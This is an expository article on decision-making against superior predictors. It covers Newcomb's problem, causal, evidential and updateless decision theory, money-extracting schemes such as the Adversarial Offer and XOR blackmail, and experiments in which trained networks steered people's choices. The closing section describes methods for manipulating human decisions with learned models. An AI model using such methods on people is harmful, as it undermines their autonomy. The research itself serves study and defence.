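# Decision-making against a superior predictor: detecting, avoiding and answering manipulation by an agent that can model you

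## Predictors, decision procedures and the gap between them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Game theory studies choices whose outcomes also depend on what other agents choose. Both fields must account for agents that forecast other agents' choices, such as a chess player who anticipates an opponent's next move, a shop that knows which customers will pay more, or a programmer who reads a rival's program before entering a contest against it. A predictor is an agent that forecasts another agent's choice. A decision procedure is the rule or program an agent uses to turn its beliefs and desires into a choice. A predictor may simulate the other agent's decision procedure by running a copy or model of it, reason about the procedure, or rely on the agent's past behaviour.

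A superior predictor can forecast another agent much better than that agent can forecast it. It can arrange bets, evidence or threats to suit its forecast before the other agent has begun to think. People have long disagreed about whether this should change how the other agent chooses, and most of the debate concerns one thought experiment.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the player. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows all this, knows that the predictor is usually right, and has plenty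 of time to think after the predictor finishes.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes this as picking the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility (how much the agent values the outcome) in cases where the agent does *a*. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right. One-boxing is then worth R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. With R at 0.9, the figures are $900,000 and $101,000. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that one-boxing is worth more once R exceeds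 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. These are measured by E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* and left alone everything that the act does not cause. The player's choice now cannot fill or empty the opaque box. If the player thinks the box is full with probability q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

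Followers of EDT nearly always win a million and followers of CDT nearly never do, so one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so rational. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewarded a disposition to choose badly, and that they made the best of the boxes they got. One-boxers are comparing people who faced different boxes, while two-boxers are comparing acts with the boxes held constant. Sjölander fairly complains that authors often claim one theory performs better without saying what they mean by performing well.

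Neal thinks that fifty-seven years of argument about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus because few people ask how the predictor makes its predictions. If it relies on statistics about similar people, Neal argues, taking both boxes is right. Near-perfect accuracy, however, would require simulating the player's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, the player cannot tell whether they are the real player or the simulated one. The simulated player's choice causes the box to be filled or left empty, so in that case even causal decision theory (CDT) favours taking one box.

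Wei Dai gave a third answer in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai puts the reader in the place of a program and asks what follows if that program returns one output instead of another on a given input. Anything that runs the same program on that input gets the same output, including a predictor that simulates it. This idea became updateless decision theory (UDT), which holds that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before any evidence came in. A policy is a plan that specifies what to do in every situation the agent might meet.

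In the ordinary Newcomb problem, UDT agrees with EDT. The 2026 paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* has a version that makes this easy to check. The agent's policy is to one-box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). With Newcomb's payoffs, raising p from 0 to 1 changes the expected winnings by $1,000,000 × (2α − 1) − $1,000. This is positive when α exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as before.

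EDT and UDT recommend different choices when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the player, on seeing it there, will take that box alone. An EDT follower who sees the million learns nothing more about the boxes' contents from its own choice, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT follower does. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) calculate that such players average $11,000 with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. A player who has made a binding commitment in advance to leave the thousand whenever the million is there averages $990,010. A UDT follower leaves the thousand in that case even if it never made such a commitment.

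The obvious objection is that a UDT player gives up a visible $1,000 at a moment when doing so gains nothing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note a practical difficulty too in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents smaller than the world they reason about: UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. A limited agent keeps running into possibilities it had never thought of.

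### Matching pennies and the value of moving first

Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome, but in most games the other player does. In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then show it. Even keeps both pennies if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. If Odd can predict Even's choice, Even loses every round.

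Even can protect itself with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If Even shows heads with probability 0.6, and Odd knows that figure but cannot foresee any particular round, Odd can show tails every time, winning six rounds in ten and gaining 0.2 pennies a round on average. If Even moves to 0.5, Odd gains nothing from knowing the probability, because heads and tails now both average zero. Zero is Even's maximin value, the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. When both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

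John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the opponent can hold them. An agent in such a game can therefore announce its best mixed strategy and lose nothing. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where announcing rock is a bad idea but announcing equal odds on all three moves does no harm. This protection fails if the predictor can foresee the draw itself. In an example of Neal's, someone "randomises" by checking whether the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The answer surprises the person doing the sum, but an accurate simulation of them would reach it too.

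Outside zero-sum games, an agent may want the other side to know what it will do. Conitzer uses this table, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, Up is better than Down for Row whatever Column does. Column can see that, so it plays Left, and each gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and 1 is also Row's maximin value. If Row instead commits to Down first and Column sees this, Column's better reply is Right, and Row gets 2. Row does even better by committing to a mixture. If Row plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Column still prefers Right (0.51 against 0.49), and Row averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Up rises towards 0.5, Row's average approaches 2.5. This limit is Row's Stackelberg value,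 the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy when the other player then responds as well as it can.

Row gains only if it knows how Column will reply and Column sees Row's commitment or can reliably predict it. A non-binding promise to play Down is not enough, because Row would always do better by breaking it. Column's payoff falls from 1 to 0.51. A player who can predict another's replies and commit first may therefore gain at the expense of a follower who makes no mistakes.

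Going for the last hundredth is risky because at exactly half and half Column is indifferent, and if Column plays Left, Row gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that for almost every set of payoffs, the leader's best commitment is either a single action or a mixture at which the follower has another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader.

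### What makes a predictor superior

One advantage a predictor can have is data. With records of enough similar people, it can predict well without understanding any of them. Neal discusses a game-show oracle who asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If nearly all such students take both boxes, her answer is enough to predict her choice. But a predictor that is accurate about a group may be less accurate about a particular member. In Neal's variation, a student who used to be a military intelligence officer may reasonably doubt that the oracle's record is good evidence about her.

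Access to the decision procedure closes that gap. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues observe that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a security job whose interviewer can read the candidate's code. The interviewer would reject a candidate who planned to steal when nobody was looking. Code is of little use, though, to a predictor that cannot run or analyse it, and computing power determines how many situations the predictor can try out on its model before the real agent meets one.

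Agents also differ in depth of mentalising, which is how many layers of "I think that you think" they can represent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects rock plays paper. An opponent who foresees that reasoning plays scissors, and a player who foresees the opponent's reasoning plays rock. The winner is whoever stops exactly one layer above the other, so extra depth helps only an agent that also judges correctly where the other stops.

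Oliver Habryka's essay *Diagonalization* takes all these advantages to their limit. Habryka calls one agent "strictly more competent" than another when it can predict, with little effort, everything the other will do, including how the other will react to its attempts at prediction. In the limit, it can make these predictions as many times as it likes. The weaker agent then becomes part of the stronger one's environment. The stronger agent tries inputs on its model of the weaker agent, by brute search if there are few enough, and uses whichever gets the reaction it wants. Read literally, "everything" would include the result of a coin toss, so Even's guaranteed average in matching pennies would drop from 0 to −1.

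No real predictor fits this definition, as Habryka acknowledges, calling it extreme and noting that it runs into the limits of computability. A program that can run the forecaster on itself and then do the opposite of the forecast will falsify any forecast. So no forecaster can handle every possible program, though many particular programs are easy to predict. The strict definition holds only where the weaker agent cannot do this. It also ignores the effort an actual predictor must spend gathering information about its target, extracting forecasts from the resulting model and searching for inputs that reliably work. This is why Habryka's defences (blinding oneself, removing the adversary, acting unpredictably) each target at least one of these steps.

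Superiority does not depend only on size, either. A reader's comment on *Diagonalization* mentions a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is simpler than the player. The player must keep its own thinking easy to follow, or the predictor will never fill the box.

### What a predictor can do with a forecast

If Odd foresees that Even will show heads, Odd has made a prediction, and Even has lost nothing yet. If Odd then shows tails and takes the penny, that is exploitation, which means gaining at another agent's expense by using a forecast of its choices. The seller in the Adversarial Offer does the same by forecasting which box the buyer will pick and stocking the boxes accordingly. Manipulation is the use of a model of an agent to choose the evidence, options or incentives that will make it act as the manipulator wants. For example, if Odd knows that Even likes to copy whatever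 won for somebody else, Odd can truthfully mention that a friend has just won with tails, wait for Even to choose tails, and show heads. Coercion works through threatened harm, as when Odd threatens to tell Even's employer about the gambling unless Even shows heads. Even has to understand a threat for it to work, but can be manipulated without noticing.

A predictor can manipulate an agent without lying, or even being selective about which truths it tells about the outside world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it can steer the agent by telling it a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, no forecast it hears can be correct. But if two different forecasts would each come true once spoken, the predictor can pick the one it prefers. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent chooses how it responds to forecasts, and can choose a pattern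 that serves it well.

Some predictors benefit the agents they predict, and an agent that hid from every predictor would lose those benefits. Brilliant's *Newcomb's Paradox*, an entry on a teaching website, describes Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller who needs a ride to town from a driver who will offer one only after predicting that the traveller will pay $100 on arrival. The traveller gets the ride if they really would pay and the driver can tell, but may be left by the road otherwise. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem likewise get their million because the predictor foresaw their choice.

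An agent that suspects it faces a superior predictor therefore has three questions to answer. Can it tell that the predictor is using a forecast against it, when much of its evidence may come from the predictor? Can it avoid this, by hiding its decision procedure or declining to interact, without losing what a friendly predictor would have given it? If it can do neither, what should it do?

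## How a predictor profits from a choice it can foresee

Newcomb's predictor gives money away, so a player who takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 has missed a bigger prize but lost nothing. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a predictor who takes the player's money instead. The player knows the rules, is not lied to and can walk away, but if he follows causal decision theory (CDT), he still accepts a deal that loses money on average.

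### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take, so both boxes hold money if she expected him to take neither. Buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer cares only about how much money he makes on average, and he has no way of randomising that she can't foresee.

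Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3 because the seller failed to predict his choice. She receives $1 and gives up 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so his expected loss to her is $0.25 per sale. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) estimates how much a box holds given that he buys it, also gets $0.75, and buys neither because that is less than the $1 price.

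A CDT follower doesn't treat his own purchase as evidence about the boxes. He gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₀ to her having forecast that he would buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Box 1 holds money unless she forecast box 1, so its chance of holding money is p₀ + p₂, and the chance for box 2 is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. That box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, so he buys it for a seeming gain of at least $0.50.

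Once he has paid, the buyer knows which box he took, so he agrees with the seller. He thinks there is a 25% chance that the box holds money and values it at $0.75. He could have predicted before paying that he would regret the purchase.

The seller can make money with much less than 75% accuracy. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε and puts $X in the boxes instead of $3. She profits if (1/2 − ε) × $X is less than $1, or X < 2/(1 − 2ε). A CDT follower is sure to buy if X is more than 2. Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) therefore works, and this range disappears only when her accuracy is exactly 50%. At 55% accuracy, ε is 0.05 and the upper limit is about $2.22. If she puts in $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least $0.05, while she earns an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or 5.5 cents, per sale.

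### Paying to avoid the offer

The buyer's loss so far is only an average, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a choice before the sale rather than letting the buyer undo the sale afterwards for a small fee, because a buyer who expects to pay that fee won't buy a box in the first place.

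The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, and he predicts his Tuesday choice as he would a stranger's. He expects to buy a box, which will hold money a quarter of the time, and to lose $0.25 on average. Paying $0.20 looks cheaper, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

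Someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the mistake is Tuesday's purchase. Some may object that in a real Dutch book the bookmaker knows no more than the customer. If a third party makes the forecast, fills the boxes and gives them to the seller closed, the seller has no extra knowledge either.

### Defences of causal decision theory

The seller needs to predict which box a CDT follower will take only slightly better than by guessing, which would be right half the time. This weakens the objection, which a supporter of CDT might raise, that nobody could predict him well enough to set up the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. By October 2020 it had reportedly won 1.61 times for every loss over some 2.2 million rounds, or about 62% of the rounds that weren't ties. The buyer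 could also be a deterministic computer program, which always gives the same output for the same input. A seller who has its code can predict it perfectly, so if CDT followers couldn't be predicted, no such program could follow CDT, which would be a strange conclusion.

Neal develops a subtler version of this defence for Newcomb insurance, a problem due to the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The player takes one box or two, then bets on whether the predictor foresaw that choice. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $75 whatever the forecast. Taking two boxes and making the same bet pays $175 if the predictor forecast one box and loses $25 if it forecast two. CDT rules out planning to bet that the predictor was right, because each such plan pays $50 less than one of these two plans whatever the forecast. But a player who settles on two boxes comes to think that the predictor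 foresaw it, which makes one box look better, and settling on one box then makes two look better again.

Neal imagines giving the player a button that switches a display between "1" and "2". The number showing becomes final at a moment the player can't foresee. A CDT follower would keep pressing. The final number would depend on stray thoughts about dinner or fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair, so predicting it with even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the whole person. Neal concludes that banning randomisation here amounts to banning CDT, and asks whether the same is true of the Adversarial Offer.

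People who dither may be hard to predict. A buyer whose choice between the boxes was unpredictable would find money half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But if the buyer is a program, a seller who can run it can see which box it finally picks. CDT doesn't require dithering either, since a buyer who thinks the boxes equally good can follow it and always take the one that comes first in the alphabet.

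Another defence is that CDT was never meant for such cases, so it is unfair to judge it by them. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. And if CDT doesn't cover predictable agents, those agents need another theory.

A third defence is to admit that CDT followers pay but deny that this is a fault, because people's plans can reasonably change. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT follower would pay to commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines him, but would take both boxes afterwards. EDT followers reverse themselves in a similar way when both boxes are transparent. In those cases, however, the player loses the power to affect the boxes, or sees what is in them, between the two decisions. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her forecast on Sunday. Some of the most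 influential arguments for maximising expected utility, which CDT is one way of doing, are themselves Dutch book arguments, so it would be odd to accept those and dismiss this one. This defence also doesn't apply to the original offer, which involves only one decision.

### Choices that undermine themselves

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, tells anyone to buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer compares his options using the beliefs he had before he started deliberating. Schwarz thinks an option must still look best at the moment of choice. Decision theorists have a similar test called ratifiability, which a choice passes if it still looks best to someone who knows they will make it.

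No option in the Adversarial Offer passes the test. The table shows what a CDT follower expects to gain from each option once he is sure what he will do, assuming the seller's errors are split equally between the other two forecasts.

| Buyer is sure he will take | Gain from box 1 | Gain from box 2 | Gain from neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 |
| Box 2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
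| Neither | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

If he is sure he will take box 1, for example, there is only a 12.5% chance that she predicted he would take box 2. That means there is an 87.5% chance that box 2 holds $3, so he would rather buy that one.

Schwarz advises the buyer to stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, does better than an EDT follower, and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable and neither is indecision. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is then better than buying a box, but can also understand the view that rationality doesn't settle what to do. Someone who knew they would foolishly buy a box on Tuesday could sensibly pay the $0.20. So on Schwarz's account CDT doesn't recommend a loss, but it gives no firm advice when the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision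 will end, and a program in that position must still output something.

Ratifiability is more useful to a buyer who can toss a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. If he takes each box with probability 1/2, each box holds money half the time and they are equally good buys, so tossing is ratifiable and earns $0.50 on average. But standard CDT never ranks tossing above both boxes, so a buyer can follow CDT without tossing. The seller could also break the tie between the boxes by always adding a cent to box 1.

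The seller can also punish randomising by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. She may be able to predict his decision to toss even if she can't predict how the coin lands. A buyer who is sure he will toss it expects empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar, so no option is ratifiable. But she may not make any money this way, since a CDT follower who suspects that she expects a toss will think both boxes are empty and buy neither.

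Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by letting her watch him choose. If she sees him toss a coin, she removes the money. Tossing now causes him to lose about $1, so a CDT follower won't do it, and the original argument for buying a box applies again. In another variant, she doesn't watch him but raises the prizes enough to outweigh his suspicion that the boxes are empty. Larger prizes require her to predict more accurately. If the prize is $30, she profits only if the box he takes is full in fewer than one in thirty sales.

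In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues define ratifiability for learning programs. A policy is ratifiable if every action it may take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. They study programs that estimate the value of each action and increasingly pick the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates become accurate, such a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes. A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, but may not exist if they jump, as they do when the seller empties the boxes at any sign that the buyer will use a coin to choose.

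If the seller can foresee a buyer's probabilities but not the particular draw, a buyer who has a ratifiable policy can't lose money on average by following it. Buying nothing is worth $0 whatever she forecast, so every option the policy might choose must be worth at least $0. This holds only if he has an option that is safe whatever the forecast.

A problem by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, which Schwarz finds more troubling, has no safe option. The player must take box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C or C for A. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the player to end up with, $100 in the next box in the cycle, and a $100 debt in the remaining one. Suppose the player has taken A. If he decides to swap, the predictor probably expected him to end up with B, so A holds the debt and B is empty. If he decides to keep A, then A is probably empty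 and B holds $100. In both cases, swapping gets him a box worth $100 more for $60, so swapping is ratifiable and a CDT follower always does it. If the predictor is perfect, he loses $60 every time, while an EDT follower keeps the first box and breaks even.

Schwarz likens this to Newcomb's problem. The CDT follower held a box containing a debt and the EDT follower did not, so the set-up favoured the EDT follower. In the Adversarial Offer, the CDT follower can't blame the set-up, because he could have kept his dollar.

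### Amending causal decision theory

One possible amendment has the buyer carry out on Tuesday the plan that CDT would have favoured on Monday. Refusing both offers is $0.20 better than paying to cancel, so the amendment avoids the Dutch book. It doesn't help with the original offer, where there is no earlier decision. It can also make important choices depend on trivial ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has a brain scan by Newcomb's predictor on Friday, and chooses between the boxes on Saturday. On one reading of the amended theory, he should take one box because he would have wanted on Thursday to commit to doing so. Without the peppermint decision, he might have no reason to take only one.

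Risk aversion might also lead a buyer who follows CDT to turn the seller down. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) examines a similar case and shows that CDT recommends the risky option only to people who are neutral about risk. But the more accurate the seller is, the bigger the prizes she can afford to offer. At 99% accuracy, she makes money with anything under $100 in the boxes, so mild risk aversion won't be enough to make the buyer refuse.

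A more promising amendment lets the buyer hold several probability estimates at once. On one of them box 1 is probably empty, and on another box 2 is. He judges each option by whichever estimate is worst for it, so each box looks like a bad deal and he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more on every estimate. Ordinary expected-utility maximisers accept at least one of any two complementary bets, where one pays whenever the other doesn't. The seller's scheme relies on buyers following this principle, which the amendment gives up.

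Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, keep CDT's decision rule but change the player's beliefs about who they are, generalising Neal's argument about simulated players. Suppose a CDT follower facing Newcomb's problem thinks there is a 50% chance of being the simulation. One-boxing then has an even chance of putting the million in the box and an even chance of giving up $1,000, so on average it comes out $499,500 ahead. They prove that suitable beliefs of this kind let CDT permit the policy that looked best in advance, as long as the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the player's policy. If it jumps, no reasonable beliefs of this kind achieve this in some cases. Their version of CDT also works badly for players who can't randomise, such as the buyer in the original Adversarial Offer.

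### XOR blackmail

EDT followers turn the seller away, but other predictors can take their money. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if it sent her a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true (a logical XOR): she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. The letter explains all this. In an earlier version, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the victim is a stock-trading program that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million.

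Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the homeowner put the chance of termites at 1% before the letter came. If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites and has lost only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure she has termites and has lost $1,000,000. Paying would be much better news, so an EDT follower pays. A CDT follower refuses, because paying can't remove any termites and would add $1,000 to her loss whether or not she has them.

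If the predictor deals with a thousand such homeowners who would all pay, the 990 without termites get the letter and send $1,000 each, while the ten with termites hear nothing. The average loss across all thousand is $10,990. If all thousand would refuse, only the ten with termites get the letter, and the average loss is $10,000. The homeowners who would pay lose an extra $990,000 in total, and just as many of their houses have termites, because their willingness to pay affects only who gets a letter. The predictor has manipulated them by choosing which true messages to send.

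The scheme still works if the predictor is only 90% accurate. A homeowner who gets the letter and refuses to pay then has termites with probability (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 8.3%, while one who gets it and pays has them with probability about 0.1%. An EDT follower expects to lose about $83,300 if they refuse and about $2,100 if they pay, so they pay.

An EDT follower who could bind herself before any letter came would promise to refuse. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she should refuse even without a promise, because refusing was the better policy from the start. She should also refuse under functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Levinstein and Soares defend. In FDT, a choice is the output of a mathematical function that others, such as a predictor, may also be computing, and the right choice is the output that would have the best results.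 FDT followers also refuse the seller's boxes, because they expect the seller's forecast to match whatever they choose.

FDT also has problems. It asks what would happen if a function gave an output that it doesn't give, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that nobody has a full theory of such impossible suppositions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also describes someone who is sure that having a child would make them miserable, but who would rather be miserable than never have existed. They have reason to think their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, they might never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having the child, although they would have a much better life if they followed CDT and stayed childless.

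### The anti-Newcomb problem

UDT followers refuse both the seller and the blackmailer, but they do worse than CDT followers in a problem designed against them. The boxes and prizes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor simulates a UDT follower in the player's place, whoever the player is, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. For a real UDT follower, this is the same as Newcomb's problem, because the simulated agent will make the same choice as the real one. It therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT follower also finds the opaque box full, but takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Given the chance beforehand, a UDT follower would turn itself into a different kind of agent.

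One proposed repair is for the agent to ask what kind of program its maker should have built. The predictor simulates a UDT follower whatever the maker builds, so the maker should build a program that takes both boxes. But the predictor could then simulate a follower of the repaired theory instead. If followers of that theory take both boxes, the opaque box is empty for everyone, so they get $1,000 and no other player can get more. If they take one box, they get $1,000,000, but a two-boxer in the same position gets $1,001,000. Taking both boxes therefore ensures that no rival does better, but it earns them $999,000 less than taking one.

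### Voluntary losses and missed gains

The same trick works against any procedure that doesn't randomise. A predictor offers ten buttons, works out which one followers of the procedure would press, and fines anyone who presses it. Followers always pay the fine, which anyone else can avoid. If the procedure picks a button at random, followers pay only a tenth of the time, and nobody else can do better. But someone could still fine everyone who uses that procedure, whatever they press. Schwarz makes this point about FDT: an engineer building an agent for a world that punished FDT followers would be wise to choose another theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average and cases where the other does. He gives an example in which EDT followers predictably do worse than CDT followers.

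So we can't expect a theory to win everywhere, and missing a gain that a rival would have made is weak evidence against it. A UDT follower misses $1,000 this way in the anti-Newcomb problem, and a CDT follower misses nearly $1 million in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer's complaint about the Adversarial Offer is more specific. They object that the buyer loses money when he had the option of losing nothing. People fined for using the wrong theory have no such option, whereas the seller's customers can all keep their money by refusing, whatever theory they follow. The same complaint applies to an EDT follower who pays the blackmailer, since refusing would have cost her nothing and left her house as it was.

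Voluntary losses also matter more in practice, because somebody else can profit from them. Someone who thinks one-boxing is right might reasonably go on following CDT if they never expect to meet Newcomb's predictor, who has to give away a million dollars to one-boxers and so has no financial reason to offer the choice. The seller, by contrast, can profit by seeking out CDT followers. She doesn't need to know which customers they are, since anyone who refuses costs her nothing. She expects to lose money only on buyers who choose a box by a coin toss she can't foresee. She loses an average of $0.50 on each of them and gains an average of $0.25 from each buyer she can predict with 75% accuracy, so she makes money on average as long as fewer than a third of her buyers toss coins.

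## How well people and machines can be modelled and steered

The seller in the Adversarial Offer makes money with forecasts only slightly better than guesses. Psychologists can already forecast people's choices that well in simple tasks. Some have also tested whether a model of how people choose is enough to change their choices.

### Training a network to steer people

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to see whether mathematical models of choice could influence people better than psychological rules of thumb. In the task, a participant chooses between two options 100 times and earns a cent for each reward found. A designer wants the participant to favour one option, the target, and decides before each choice which options will pay if chosen. Both options must get exactly 25 rewards over the session, so the designer can't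 give the target more rewards and can only control when they come.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this task to build an automatic manipulator. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its inputs, to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. After each choice and its result, the network gave a probability for each possible next choice, and training raised the probability it gave to the choice the person made.

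They then froze this "learner model" and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary received the learner model's running summary, assigned the rewards, and scored a point whenever the learner model picked the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on real people. Finally, Dezfouli and colleagues recruited 157 new participants online. The learner model now only tracked each person's choices, so that the adversary could keep assigning rewards as it had in training.

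These participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both options had the same number of rewards. The adversary had steered the learner model to the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and the people in the test. They also warn that an adversary can push the learner model into situations that were rare in the training data, where it imitates people badly.

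In simulations, the adversary usually began by rewarding the target often. Once the learner model had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it less often, saving rewards for later, and used up the alternative's quota on turns when the learner model was unlikely to choose it. One simulated player tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try at the alternative, so the adversary put a reward on the alternative on those turns. The adversary manipulated choices without giving false feedback, since a participant who picked a rewarded option always got the reward.

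The adversary needed a model of the right kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard rule that moves its estimate of an option's value towards each new result, and it got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. When they swapped the two adversaries, the one trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got the model of people to choose it only 58.1% of the time.

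In their second task, people had to press a key when a common shape appeared and do nothing when a rare one did. The rare shape appeared in 10% of the 350 trials, and the adversary chose which ones. Here the adversary, which was trained on a model of 770 people, got no information about how the current participant was responding. It put more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert to them. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

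The third task was a ten-round trust game. Each round, an investor gets 20 units and sends some of them to a trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. The adversary played the trustee. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them than either the first version or the random trustee did, so the same method can work for or against the person it models.

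### How much the model adds

The competition's results came out in 2025, and two papers drew opposite lessons from them. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded that quantitative models shaped choices most successfully. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, the winning schedule used CATIE, a model that combines people's responses to average rewards and trends with their inertia and their urge to explore. It beat schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition.

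But *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that a rule its authors wrote by hand beat every other entry. The rule assumes that people like regular patterns. At first it rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. Choosing the other option interrupts the pattern. That option's rewards mostly fall on turns when the person is about to collect one from the target, or are left until the end. The rule used no fitted model of anyone, yet people chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate Dezfouli's trained network had achieved.

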